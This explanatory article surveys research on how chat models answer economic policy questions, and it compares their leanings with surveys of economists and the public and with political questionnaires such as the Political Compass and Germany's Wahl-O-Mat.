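# How chat models answer questions on redistribution, taxation and market regulation

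## What an economic opinion is and how a chat model is asked for one

Chat models are large language models that developers have trained further to answer users in conversation. The best known are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People ask them about taxes, wages and trade, and since the start of 2023 researchers have questioned them on these subjects more systematically, mostly to find out whether the answers lean towards state intervention or towards markets. The results conflict, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers asked and what they compared the answers with.

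The statement "the federal minimum wage should be raised" is an example of what survey researchers call an item, a single question or statement put to a respondent. The US federal minimum wage is the lowest hourly pay that national law allows for most workers. *How Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage Could Affect Employment and Family Income*, an online calculator from the Congressional Budget Office (the nonpartisan agency that gives Congress economic estimates), last updated in January 2024, lists it as $7.25, unchanged since 2009. A researcher can get a chat model's answer to this item in several ways, which do not all measure the same thing.

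### Ways of putting the item

Most studies use forced choice, in which the researcher gives the model a list of answers and tells it to pick one and write nothing else. The list is usually a Likert scale (an ordered set running from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree"). The Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements, 14 of them about the economy, offers four such answers and no neutral one. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, reviewed twelve studies that had given this test to language models and found that ten used a prompt meant to make the model choose. Such prompts are useful because, without them, three of the four GPT versions in their own experiments never picked an option. Fixed answers are also easy to collect and count. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) uses millions of responses,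 and longer written answers would have been computationally impractical at that scale. However, the results are less reliable, since small changes in the prompt can change the answer.

Users seldom write like that. Someone who wants to know about the minimum wage is more likely to type "they're voting on a higher minimum wage here, is it a good idea?" and get several paragraphs back. Röttger and colleagues came closer to this by asking for a blog post or an opinion piece on each statement. They then had a second model, GPT-4, sort the texts into "agree", "disagree" and "neither". They checked 200 of its decisions by hand, and 99 to 100 per cent matched the human labels. But they still told the model being tested to take a clear stance. An ordinary user gives no such instruction, and the reply may well present both sides without choosing one.

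A researcher can also assign the model a role. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) opened their prompt with "You are an expert academic economist". They asked for one of five answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", a sentence or two of reasoning, and a confidence score from 1 to 10. Their 885 items came from the Economic Experts Panel, in which the Clark Center at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business polls groups of academic economists on policy. This wording arguably makes the reply closer to a guess at how economists would answer than to what the model would write without the role.

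The last common method is a choice among scenarios. Chupilkin (2025), in *Left Leaning Models*, told the model that it was the finance minister of "Country X" and that the cabinet would decide next week on a large fiscal-stimulus package. The prompt listed staff projections for seven outcomes (growth, inequality, environmental harm, public debt, inflation, unemployment and financial stability), each set either high or low, and the model returned a number from 0 for "definitely reject" to 100 for "definitely adopt". Chupilkin ran all 128 (2⁷) combinations for each of five policies, for a total of 640 scenarios. Because the outcomes vary in every combination, a regression can estimate how much each one moved the score. This design is called a conjoint experiment. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a different kind of choice, in which GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok divide social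 budgets for Spain and Germany.

A model could, without contradicting itself, tick "agree" on the Likert item, lay out both sides for a casual user, vote "uncertain" as an economist, and, as finance minister, reject a package that raises unemployment.

### Why a chat model has an answer at all

A language model first learns by predicting how passages continue in a very large body of text. On the minimum wage, that text includes textbooks, newspaper columns, party programmes, journal articles and many arguments between strangers, so the model can produce almost any position that people have written down. Later training narrows the range. Human raters or other models compare candidate replies, and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones rated higher. Röttger and colleagues argue that it is meaningful to ask about a model's positions because this second stage sets defaults. They write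 of opinions "manifested in" a model without claiming that it has them, and "opinion" has that sense here.

A third influence is the operator, the company that offers the model to users. It can add instructions before the conversation starts, for example to stay neutral on political questions. Researchers who use a model through its developer's programming interface, as Gürdal and Torul did, usually bypass the consumer app's instructions, so their results may differ from what app users see.

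Answers also vary between runs of the same prompt. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the software then draws one. A setting called temperature (T) controls the draw. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose "agree" has probability 0.6 and "disagree" 0.4. At temperature 1, a hundred runs give about 60 agreements. At 0.5, they give about 69, because 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) ≈ 0.69. At zero, the software always takes the most likely option, so all hundred runs should give "agree". Gürdal and Torul used temperature zero, which makes a study easier to repeat but can make a near-even split look like a firm view. Chupilkin used temperature 1 and ran every scenario 100 times, for 64,000 answers in all.

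### The economic axis

Political questionnaires commonly place a respondent on two scales. One covers social and cultural questions and runs from libertarian to authoritarian. The other covers economic questions and runs from favouring state intervention and redistribution to favouring markets and limited government. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, describe the two ends of the economic scale in terms that suit most of the literature. An intervention-oriented view favours government action to correct market failures, reduce inequality and expand social insurance. A market-oriented view favours market-determined outcomes, individual responsibility and a limited state. These labels are less ambiguous than "left" and "right", which in everyday use also cover views on abortion, immigration and policing.

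Five policy areas make up most of the economic items that researchers have put to chat models:

- welfare and redistribution, such as cash benefits and public health insurance
- progressive taxation, meaning higher tax rates on higher incomes
- minimum wages
- trade, above all tariffs on imports
- regulation of products, finance, labour and the environment

A person can favour the market on one economic question and intervention on another. For example, an economist can agree with the statement in the Kent Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* that it is bad policy to refuse to liberalise trade until partner countries adopt new labour or environmental rules, and also want a carbon tax, a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide that a firm emits. Both positions can rest on the view that prices should reflect costs. A tariff moves the price of an imported good away from what it costs to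 supply, while a carbon tax moves the price of fuel closer to its full cost, including damage to the climate. But on the economic axis, free trade counts as market-oriented and the carbon tax as intervention-oriented. The Political Compass Test adds weighted answers into one economic coordinate, and in such a sum the two positions can cancel out and make an economist with firm views look moderate.

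### Expected effects and weights

The Kent Clark Center gave its US panel two statements about raising the federal minimum wage to $9. Statement A was that the increase would make it "noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find employment". Statement B was that the costs were small enough, compared with the benefits for low-skilled workers who can find jobs, to make the increase "a desirable policy".

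Statement A raises a factual question that evidence could settle in principle, although David Cutler of Harvard and Richard Schmalensee of MIT had some trouble with the word "noticeably". Statement B raises a value question, because nobody can answer it without deciding how gains for some workers compare with losses for others. Austan Goolsbee of Chicago wrote beside it, "Depends what your social welfare function looks like". A social welfare function is a rule for adding up the gains and losses of different people. Joseph Altonji of Yale expected a small loss of low-skilled jobs, but thought higher pay would still raise the expected earnings of low-skilled workers as a group. Caroline Hoxby of Stanford thought that, within this group, the medium-skilled were most likely to gain and the least skilled were most likely to end up unemployed.

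So a policy opinion has two parts. Expected effects are what a person thinks the policy will do, and weights are how much the person cares about each result. In the simplest form:

**support for policy p = sum over outcomes k of (weight on k) × (expected change in k under p)**

A positive total means support and a negative one means opposition. In *Effects on Employment and Family Income of Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage* (2019), CBO estimated that a minimum of $15 by 2025 would raise the pay of 17.0 million workers in an average week and leave 1.3 million others without a job. Suppose three people care only about these two outcomes, and each gives one point for every million workers with higher pay.

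| | Weight per million jobs lost | Expected gain in pay (million workers) | Expected job losses (million) | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | −10 | 17.0 | 1.3 | 17.0 − 13.0 = **+4.0** |
| Ben | −15 | 17.0 | 1.3 | 17.0 − 19.5 = **−2.5** |
| Cora | −10 | 17.0 | 3.7 | 17.0 − 37.0 = **−20.0** |

Ada and Ben agree on every effect of the policy and still disagree about the policy. What divides them is whether a lost job is worse than about thirteen pay rises (17.0 / 1.3 ≈ 13). Ada and Cora have identical weights and disagree because Cora expects more people to lose their jobs. Her figure is not eccentric. CBO put the chance at about two in three that the loss would fall somewhere between zero and 3.7 million, and noted that many studies find little or no effect on employment while many others find substantial reductions. (The example holds the number of pay rises fixed, which is a simplification.)

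Ben and Cora would both tick "disagree" on a Likert scale. Yet a convincing new study that put the loss at 1.3 million would persuade Cora to agree with Ada, but not Ben.

Real opinions are more complicated than the formula, as the minimum wage shows. The bare item leaves out the size of the increase, which matters because CBO's 2019 median estimate of job losses rises from practically nothing at $10 to 0.3 million at $12 and 1.3 million at $15. It also leaves out the alternative, and a policy that scores above zero against doing nothing can still score below another policy. Several panellists, including Pete Klenow of Stanford and Christopher Udry of Northwestern, commented that they would rather expand the earned income tax credit, which tops up low wages through the tax system.

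Strictly, "expected" in the formula refers to the mean of the possible outcomes, which can differ from the median when estimates are lopsided, as they are for job losses. CBO's *The Budgetary and Economic Effects of S. 2488* (2023) gave a mean estimate of 0.7 million additional jobless workers for a later bill that would have raised the minimum wage to $17 by July 2029. SHRM, a trade body for personnel managers, reported that the median was 0.5 million. The mean is higher because there is a small chance of very large losses. Some people also object to a policy whatever it does, for instance because they think the state should not set wages. The formula leaves out their objection unless it counts the intervention itself as an outcome.

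The split matters for research on chat models because a plain "agree" reveals only the total. A researcher can study the weights by supplying the effects. Chupilkin's scenarios, for example, state unemployment in the prompt, so the model does not have to predict it. His regression has the same additive form as the formula above and accounted for more than 80 per cent of the variation in the scores of his main model, GPT-4o mini. Each coefficient is a weight multiplied by the gap between "low" and "high", so it depends partly on how wide he made that gap.

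A researcher can ask what effects a model expects without asking what is desirable. Lee and colleagues gave models a cause, an outcome and a paragraph of context from a published economics or finance study, and asked only for the direction of the effect (positive, negative, none or mixed). They are particularly interested in cases where the two ends of the economic axis predict different directions, and their example is the minimum wage. A market-oriented analyst expects higher labour costs to reduce hiring, whereas an intervention-oriented one expects stronger demand or better matching of workers to jobs to keep employment up.

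The two parts may not be independent. In that example, people who care most about low pay may be more willing to believe that raising it eliminates few jobs. In *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*, Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998) surveyed labour and public economists at 40 leading US research universities and found that their policy positions tracked their answers on values more closely than their estimates of the relevant economic quantities. The working-paper version, *Why do Economists Disagree About Policy?* (Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba, 1997), adds that the economists were more confident in their estimates than they should have been, given how widely those estimates varied.

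### What an answer can be compared with

A model's answer can be called biased only relative to a reference point. That point can be public opinion, as measured by surveys of the general population, or the opinion of professional economists. Gürdal and Torul, for example, compare each model's vote with the most common vote on the economists' panel. Other options are the midpoint between political parties and the zero point of a questionnaire's scale. For factual items, the reference point can also be published evidence, which Lee and colleagues use to mark a predicted effect as right or wrong.

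## What the public and professional economists think about taxes, wages, trade and regulation

In surveys, economists and the public often differ widely. Economists favor markets more than the public does on trade and price controls, but they favor government intervention more on several questions about taxes and public spending. Economists disagree with each other about the minimum wage.

### The Economic Experts Panel

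The Economic Experts Panel, from which Gürdal and Torul took their items, began in 2011 with 41 economists. Chicago Booth chose senior professors in equal numbers from seven US departments: Berkeley, Chicago, Harvard, MIT, Princeton, Stanford and Yale. It wanted a mix of ages and of Democrats, Republicans and independents. Even so, the panel is not typical of economists. In 2023 the US panel had 35 men and six women, with an average age of 61, according to the Economics Observatory, a British website that explains economic research. Booth has added a European panel, and its Clark Center polls more than 80 economists across the two.

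Panellists answer each statement on a five-point Likert scale, or choose "no opinion", and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. They can add a comment, and their answers appear online under their names. For example, one Berkeley economist's page at the Clark Center shows a vote on President Biden's proposal to cap annual rent increases by corporate landlords at 5 per cent. The economist agreed, with a confidence of 5, that the cap would make middle-income Americans substantially better off. The panel's median vote was "disagree", with a median confidence of 6.

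"Substantially" has had a fixed meaning since September 2022, when the Center limited itself to two words for the size of an effect. A "substantial" effect is large enough to matter for the behaviour in question, while a "measurable" effect only needs a clear direction.

Panellists rarely contradict each other outright. Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, found that only 6 per cent of answers to 80 statements from the panel's first year or so opposed the consensus. The University of Bristol's economics blog, which covers both panels and nearly 400 questions, puts the figure at about 8 per cent. The low rate of disagreement depends partly on what Booth chose to ask, because some of the statements are easy to agree on. Van Gunten, Martin and Teplitskiy (2016), in *Consensus, Polarization, and Alignment in the Economics Profession*, point to textbook items on the gold standard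 and on predicting share prices. On 30 per cent of the items they studied, nobody voted against the most common answer.

### Surveys of the wider profession

The American Economic Association (AEA), the main professional body for economists in the United States, has a much broader membership than the panel. Researchers have surveyed its members since 1976, with later rounds by Alston, Kearl and Vaughan in 1990 and by Fuller and Geide-Stevenson in 2000 and 2011. The latest round, reported in *Consensus among economists 2020* (Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez, 2021), ran from December 2020 into 2021. The AEA sent 46 propositions to about 8,100 members, and the researchers kept 1,436 responses after removing likely duplicates and responses from people working outside the United States.

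Members choose between "agree", "agree with proviso" and "disagree". The researchers count the first two as general agreement, which makes agreement easy to reach. On the proposition that a minimum wage increases unemployment among young and unskilled workers, 30 per cent agreed, 35 per cent agreed with a proviso and 35 per cent disagreed, so general agreement was 65 per cent. An economist who adds a proviso may mean that the effect depends on how high the minimum is, and might well have voted "uncertain" on Booth's panel.

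To measure how spread out the answers are, Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez use a relative entropy index:

**ε = −(sum of p × log₂ p) / log₂ 3**

Here p is the share of members who chose each of the three answers. The index is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when all three are equally common. The minimum-wage proposition scores 1.00 after rounding, so members were split almost equally among the three answers. "Tariffs and import quotas usually reduce general economic welfare" scores 0.69, with 95 per cent in general agreement.

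Economists have held that view of tariffs for decades (general agreement was also 95 per cent in 1990), but their views on wages and redistribution have changed considerably. In 1990, 63 per cent agreed outright that a minimum wage raises unemployment among the young and unskilled, more than twice the share in the latest round. Over the same period, general agreement that US incomes should be more equal rose from 68 to 86 per cent, and general agreement that government spending should fall relative to national income dropped from 61 to 43 per cent.

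Some of this movement may come from changes in who replied. The latest round was the first sent online instead of by post, and earlier rounds did not report members' politics. This makes it hard to tell how many economists changed their minds and how much the group of respondents changed. In the latest round, 47 per cent of those who gave an ideology called themselves liberal or very liberal, 42 per cent moderate, and 11 per cent conservative or very conservative. Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez suspect that new research explains the largest shifts, but they had not yet tested this.

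### How far economists are from the public

Sapienza and Zingales (2013) make the most direct comparison in *Economic Experts versus Average Americans*. They took 19 statements on which Booth's panel had voted and put them, mostly in simpler language, to a representative sample of Americans. The telephone surveys ran between December 2011 and December 2012, with roughly 1,000 households in each wave. (Zingales was a member of the panel and a director of the Booth initiative that runs it.) The share who agreed with a statement differed between the two groups by an average of 35 percentage points.

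The table combines some of their statements with others from the AEA survey and the Economics Observatory. Words in quotation marks are the original wording. Where a statement had two versions, the table quotes the one put to the public.

| Policy area | Statement | Date | Public: agree (%) | Economists: agree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes | Raising the top bracket's tax rate by one point "would increase federal tax revenue over the next 10 years" | 2011–12 | 66 | 97 |
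| Taxes | A windfall tax on large oil companies, paid out to households, would be "an efficient means to protect the average US household" | 2023 | 77 | 54 |
| Redistribution | "The distribution of income in the U.S. should be more equal" | 2020–21 | – | 86 (65 outright) |
| Wages | "A minimum wage increases unemployment among young and unskilled workers" | 2020–21 | – | 65 (30 outright) |
| Trade | The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) has left the average American better off | 2011–12 | 46 | 95 |
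| Trade | "Buy American" rules for federal purchases "have a significant positive impact on U.S. manufacturing employment" | 2011–12 | 76 | 11 |
| Trade | "Tariffs and import quotas usually reduce general economic welfare" | 2020–21 | – | 95 (69 outright) |
| Regulation | A gasoline tax is "a less expensive way to reduce CO2 emissions than mandatory standards for cars" | 2011–12 | 23 | 93 |
| Regulation | It "would serve the US economy well" to ban large companies from charging "an excessive price during an exceptional market shock" | 2023 | 80 | 7 |
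| Regulation | "Antitrust laws should be enforced vigorously" | 2020–21 | – | 93 (68 outright) |

The rows dated 2011–12 are from Sapienza and Zingales. Those dated 2020–21 are from the AEA survey, which did not question the public. The 2023 rows need the most caution, because the Economics Observatory recruited only 100 members of the public, most of them under 45, and its percentages leave out everyone without an opinion. That left about 40 people on excessive prices, so the figure of 80 per cent could easily be off by 12 points in either direction. An error of that size would matter little to the 73-point gap, but the 23-point gap on the windfall tax is much less secure. All the figures for the public predate the US tariff increases of 2025, and opinions on trade may have changed since.

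Economists favour the market more than the public does most clearly on trade and price controls. In the Economics Observatory's comparison, two-thirds of the public with an opinion blamed inflation partly on dominant corporations using their power to raise prices, against 12 per cent of economists. In more recent votes listed by the Clark Center, the median panellist also took the pro-market side, disagreeing that the gains to the US economy from tripling tariffs on Chinese steel and aluminium would outweigh the losses, and agreeing that Biden's rent cap would substantially reduce the number of apartments available.

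On public spending and taxes, economists often favour intervention more than the public does. In Sapienza and Zingales's data, 70 per cent of the panel thought that the benefits of the 2008 bank bailouts outweighed the costs, compared with 39 per cent of the public. Panellists were also more confident that a higher top tax rate would raise revenue. In the AEA survey, 88 per cent generally agreed that universal health insurance would increase economic welfare, and the same share thought that the long-run benefits of higher taxes on fossil fuels outweigh the short-run costs. The panel's median vote was that making the 2017 US tax cuts permanent would add to deficits without measurably raising growth.

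The gasoline-tax item, which produced the widest gap among Sapienza and Zingales's 19 statements, fits neither direction. Respondents judged which of two interventions was cheaper, and economists chose the tax, which works through prices.

Sapienza and Zingales also asked both groups about their general attitudes. In *Economic Experts vs. Average Americans*, the preliminary version of their paper, agreement that government intervention usually cannot improve on the market was 2.8 out of 5 among panellists and 3.4 among the public. Yet panellists trusted both the market (3.7 against 2.5) and the government (3.0 against 2.4) more than the public did. That combination, like support for both free trade and a carbon tax, is hard to place on a single economic axis.

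The size of a gap also depends on how researchers treat "uncertain" answers. Sapienza and Zingales compare the percentage of all respondents who agreed, so an uncertain economist counts the same as one who disagrees. By this measure, 67 per cent of the public and 39 per cent of economists agreed that chief executives are paid more than they add to their firms' value, but 52 per cent of the economists were uncertain or had no opinion. Among those who took a side, 81 per cent of economists and 74 per cent of the public agreed, which reverses the gap. Excluding uncertain answers widens the gap on school vouchers, which let parents spend public education money at a school of their choice. That gap was originally five points, the smallest of any item, but among those who took a side, 90 per cent of economists and 62 per cent of the public thought that most students would be better off.

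### Why the answers differ

Economists and the public may disagree because economists know more. Sapienza and Zingales found that the gap was wider on topics where fewer economists were uncertain, as one would expect if training leads economists to a correct answer that other people miss. They tested this explanation by telling some respondents that nearly all economic experts agreed with a statement before asking for their opinion. Support for the gasoline tax rose from 23 to 26 per cent and belief in the benefits of NAFTA from 46 to 51 per cent. With about 1,000 households in each wave, the first change could be chance and the second is of borderline statistical significance. Agreement that share prices are hard to predict fell from 55 to 42 per cent.

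This is good evidence that people do not simply defer to economists. It is weaker evidence about whether knowing more would change their views, since respondents heard that experts agreed but not why. However, Sapienza and Zingales report that the average gap was 32 points among people with a graduate degree, compared with 37 among people with at most a high-school education, and that having taken an economics class made no difference.

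Sapienza and Zingales suggest that economists and the public disagree because they are answering different questions. An economist who compares a carbon tax with fuel standards is likely to assume that the government can return the revenue to taxpayers. Many other people do not believe that it would. Sapienza and Zingales asked respondents who preferred standards whether they would change their minds if the government promised to cut their other taxes to make up for the gasoline tax. Only 17 per cent said yes. Of the rest, 51 per cent said that they did not trust the government to pay the money back, and 14 per cent said that they did not trust experts. Most people were also aware that standards have a cost, as 70 per cent of the public expected them to make cars more expensive.

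Trust in government also predicted support for the carbon tax and NAFTA among the public, but not among economists. The two groups expect different effects from a carbon tax because they have different policies in mind, one with a rebate and one without.

Economists may also read statements more literally than the public does. In the panel, 92 per cent agreed that the 2009 fiscal stimulus had lowered unemployment, but only 53 per cent agreed that its benefits would exceed its costs. Among the public, the figures were 46 and 43 per cent. The statement about unemployment is literally true if $800 billion created a single extra job, but Sapienza and Zingales hypothesise that the public answered both questions as if asked whether the stimulus was a good idea. Panellists also vote under their own names, which may encourage them to answer as if in an exam.

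Economists and the public may also differ because economists add up gains and losses across the whole population, while other people think of those who lose. A trade agreement can raise average income and still leave many people worse off. Of the respondents who thought NAFTA had made the average citizen worse off, 20 per cent gave being personally worse off as their reason. But items explicitly about the average person had some of the smallest gaps and some of the largest, so this cannot explain the overall pattern.

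Differences in wording complicate all of these explanations. Economists answered a question about a tax on the carbon in all fuels, whereas the public answered one about a tax on gasoline, which drivers pay at the pump. Nordhaus and Rivers (2023), in *The People and the Experts*, avoided this problem by asking 2,056 Americans and 36 members of the panel identical questions. They scored answers from −1 to +1, where +1 means complete agreement with the expert view. One item was that free trade raises productivity and consumer choice, and that "in the long run these gains far outweigh negative effects on domestic employment". Economists averaged 0.62 and the public −0.04, so the gap on trade is not an effect of wording.

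The survey results also show that public opinion on economics is unstable. On average, a quarter of respondents answered "don't know", and about 15 per cent changed their position when the researchers reversed a statement. Ideology, religion and trust in institutions predicted answers better than education did. Views on whether abortion should be legal were among the five best predictors of answers on whether a large minimum-wage increase would reduce employment. This link is hard to explain by supposing that the public reads economic questions less literally than economists do.

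Nordhaus and Rivers treat the economists' answers as correct and the public's disagreement with them as a lack of knowledge. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, makes a similar argument using the 1996 Survey of Americans and Economists on the Economy. He argues that voters tend to err in the same direction, for example by underestimating the benefits of markets and of trade with foreigners, so their mistakes do not cancel out.

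Critics can reply that economists may believe what suits them, since they are well paid and hold secure jobs. But in *Me on Economists' Ideological Divide*, Caplan reports that income poorly predicted economists' beliefs in the survey and that job security rarely mattered. Politics is harder for him to dismiss, because disagreement among economists correlated most with ideology and, to a lesser extent, party. Sapienza and Zingales's results raise a more basic problem for the argument. A respondent who rejects a carbon tax because they expect no rebate may be disagreeing with economists about what politicians will do, and economists have no special authority on that.

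### How economists' politics affect their votes

Gordon and Dahl looked for political camps on the panel and found none. They grouped panellists by how similarly they voted and found no sign of two or more sizeable groups. They also picked out statements on which a believer in efficient markets should answer differently from someone worried about inequality or market failure. If there were camps, some economists would consistently give the pro-market answer and others would consistently reject it. Instead, the answers fit a model in which all panellists were equally likely to give the pro-market answer (p = 0.70). Panellists differed more in how willing they were to take a definite position, and they were much more willing when the academic literature on a topic was large.

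Van Gunten and colleagues reached a different conclusion using nearly 200 questions and principal components analysis, which is better suited to detecting a gradual spread of opinion. The method looks for a single scale along which people's answers to many questions line up. The main scale in the panel's votes ran from market-oriented to intervention-oriented. For instance, panellists who supported school vouchers were also more likely to oppose limits on price rises during weather emergencies and to think that laws against ticket resale hurt consumers. Questions on the minimum wage and the 2009 stimulus were among those most closely tied to the scale. None of 1,000 random reshufflings of the votes produced a scale that explained as much of the variation.

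Panellists who had served in Republican administrations or had ties to right-leaning think tanks scored as more market-oriented on this scale. Those employed at Chicago, Stanford and Yale also scored as more market-oriented than those at Harvard, MIT, Princeton and Berkeley. Where panellists had studied made no detectable difference, which suggests that departments hire like-minded people more than they change their students' views.

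The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Gordon and Dahl looked mainly for separate camps, and Van Gunten and colleagues agree that there are none, since many panellists sit in the middle. The scale also explains only 10 to 12 per cent of the variation in the panel's votes. But on items such as the minimum wage, the result depends partly on which economists Booth invited.

Evidence from outside the panel supports the link with politics. Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024), in *Political Language in Economics*, trained a model on phrases in economists' academic articles and could predict the political behaviour of economists outside its training data. This suggests that politics is visible in economists' research as well as in their policy advice, although it does not show that politics changed the findings. Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said?*, asked 2,425 economists in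 19 countries to evaluate statements by prominent economists and randomly varied the name attached to each statement. In the discussion-paper version, the effect of changing or removing the name differed substantially with the participant's political orientation. Differences in evidence cannot explain this, because the statements stayed the same.

Economists' views also differ by gender, and ideology explains only part of the difference. In *Engendering Pluralism in Economics* (2024), Javdani finds that support for some progressive positions falls more sharply among male economists than among female economists as ideology moves to the right. On a US panel of 35 men and six women, the median vote mostly reflects the men's views.

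## Political questionnaires and party-matching tests

Most claims that chat models lean left on economics are based on questionnaires written for people. Some, such as the Political Compass Test, use a person's answers to place them on a scale. Others, called voting advice applications, compare a person's answers on policy statements with those of parties or candidates and show the closest matches. Chat models usually land on the side that favours more government intervention in both kinds of test, but how far depends heavily on the wording of the prompt and on where the test's makers put the centre.

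### How the Political Compass Test produces an economic score

The Political Compass test went online in 2001. It treats left and right as "essentially a measure of economics" and places social views on a separate scale. The economic scale runs from −10 (left) to +10 (right). Some of the propositions are about policy, such as "The rich are too highly taxed" and "Protectionism is sometimes necessary in trade". Others are closer to expressions of feeling, such as regret that drinking water is now a branded product.

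The makers do not publish the scoring formula. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reconstructed it by submitting answers and working back from the scores. In this reconstruction, 18 of the 62 propositions count towards the economic score and 43 towards the social score, so at least one counts towards neither. Both scales are 20 points long, so the economic propositions carry more weight on average. Changing an answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic score by an average of 1.11 points, compared with 0.47 points for the social score.

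Two reversed answers can therefore move a model by more than two points on economics. If a respondent answered at random, the economic score would have a standard deviation of about 2.0 points (√3.91), compared with 1.2 for the social score (√1.54). The economic score is noisier, so small differences between models on it mean little.

The zero point of the Political Compass depends on the propositions and weights its makers chose, not on the average of any population. By contrast, Pew Research Center (2012) centred the scales of its party quiz on the average registered voter in the United States, so a score of zero represents a typical American voter. The Political Compass is meant to apply to all democracies, and its makers describe narrowing it to fit current politics as blowing "with prevailing political winds". This choice is defensible but has odd results. For example, Daniel Mitchell,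 a libertarian economist, has complained that the site places Hillary Clinton on the economic right.

Agreeing with some propositions also moves a respondent's score to the left, even though the views are not especially left-wing. One is that governments should penalise businesses that mislead the public, which many free-market economists would accept as a law against fraud. Another is that a free market needs limits on the power of multinationals to create monopolies. Members of the American Economic Association overwhelmingly favour vigorous antitrust enforcement, so most would probably agree and be scored further left.

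### Results since 2023

Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte were among the first to give the Political Compass test to ChatGPT. They typed the propositions into its web page by hand and published the result in January 2023. According to the review by Röttger and colleagues, ChatGPT scored about −7 on the economic scale and −5 on the social scale, which is left-wing and libertarian. A year later, David Rozado tested 24 models, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and Llama. He put GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, at about −5 on the economic scale. He also gave the models several other political tests and found that they leaned the same way across them. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* defends its use of the Political Compass by citing this finding.

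That agreement is weaker support than it looks, because tests with a similar format can share the same faults. Rozado's procedure also added some noise, because he picked an answer at random if a model gave no valid one in ten attempts.

Researchers never settled the size of the lean, even for GPT-3.5. In Röttger and colleagues' review, the studies that forced it to choose an answer in English found economic scores from about −3 to −7. OpenAI's updates to the model may explain part of this spread, but three of the reviewed studies used the same version, text-davinci-003, and still got different scores. Rozado made it choose from the listed answers in 2023 and got about −5. Feng and colleagues let it respond freely, classified the responses with a second model, and got about 0. Thapa and colleagues used that method with a Bangla translation and got about +2, on the market-oriented side.

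Newer models have mostly stayed on the left. The best-known continuing record is TrackingAI, a website where the journalist Maxim Lott gives the Political Compass propositions to a range of chat models every day. He offers them the four standard answers and encourages them to justify their choice in two to five sentences. For 2023, he reported that every major model was economically left-wing, with Claude among the most moderate and Google's Bard among the most extreme. If a model refuses a question ten times, Lott marks the refusal and scores the model's most recent answer instead. This keeps the record complete, but if a model has become more reluctant to answer, its score may be based on old answers.

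Refusals have become a bigger problem since then. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots in late 2025 with Rozado's prompt. It got no answers from Gemini and few from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes added that its choice was arbitrary. Most of the other mainstream chatbots answered after one or two reminders and still scored left of centre.

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was the exception, having moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass since Rozado's test. The New York Times had compared the May and July 2025 versions on a set of political questions and found that more than half of the answers had shifted right, particularly those about government and the economy, so the change in Grok's economic score was probably real. On Pew's Political Typology Quiz, however, Brookings found that Grok came out on the left,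 as an "establishment liberal". The quiz has 16 questions and combines economic and social views on a single scale, so a model that had moved right mainly on economics could still be classed as liberal.

Developers can train a chatbot to take right-wing positions on economics. Arya, made by the conservative social network Gab, was the most right-wing of the seven chatbots on both Political Compass scales, but it gave different answers to the same question 42.5 per cent of the time. Truth Search, the chatbot on Donald Trump's Truth Social, scored left of centre, although it cited only a few outlets, all conservative.

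### Comparing models with parties

Voting advice applications avoid some of the arbitrariness of the Political Compass because they compare answers with the positions of real parties. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, run by a federal agency for political education, is one of the most popular. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, gave its 38 statements for the 2025 federal election to open models from the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Simplescaling families, in German and in English. They coded "yes" as 0, "neutral" as 1 and "no" as 2, and measured each model's agreement with each party as follows:

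**agreement = average over statements of (1 − ½ × |party's answer − model's answer|)**

A matching answer earns one point, a neutral answer paired with a yes or no earns half a point, and opposite answers earn nothing. Each party then receives seats in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its agreement with the model's answers, and the final score is the average position of those seats. Die Linke counts as −1, the Social Democrats as −0.5, the Greens as 0, the Christian Democrats as +0.5 and the AfD as +1, following the order in which the parties sit in the Bundestag.

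Suppose a model agrees with these five parties on 70, 65, 65, 45 and 40 per cent of the points. The average position is (−70 − 32.5 + 0 + 22.5 + 40) / 285 ≈ −0.14, a left lean of 14 per cent. In practice the measure always stays far below 100 per cent, because even a model that copied Die Linke's answers would agree with the other parties on many statements.

Every model leaned left, and the larger ones leaned further. The average lean was 9 per cent for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), 14 per cent for those with 32 billion and 22 per cent for the two largest, which were Llama models with 70 billion. Each group contained few models, so other differences between them could explain part of this. Switching between German and English changed the lean by 3.5 percentage points on average, and Simplescaling S1 gave 21 neutral answers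 in German and none in English.

The study has two limitations as evidence on economic opinions. The Wahl-O-Mat covers all of politics, and Exler and colleagues did not separate the economic statements from the rest. Their scale also has an unusual centre. It places the Greens, whom they describe as centre-left, at zero, and the parliament Germans elected in 2025 to the right of centre.

Stephanie Brandl and Frederik Hjorth of the University of Copenhagen and Mathias Wessel Tromborg of Aarhus University tested models including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen in February and March 2026. They used statements from the 2022 and 2026 Danish candidate tests, which help voters find the candidates closest to them, and mapped the statements onto separate economic and libertarian-authoritarian dimensions. The University of Copenhagen's announcement, *Researchers: Chatbots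 are biased and should not be used for political advice*, reports that all the models were at the centre or to the left of it, close to the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party.

The announcement gives the models' overall position but not their scores on the economic dimension. The two parties it mentions differ a good deal on the environment and immigration, so closeness to both does not show where the models stand on taxes or regulation. Still, the study used recent models, so it is useful evidence that the general lean has persisted.

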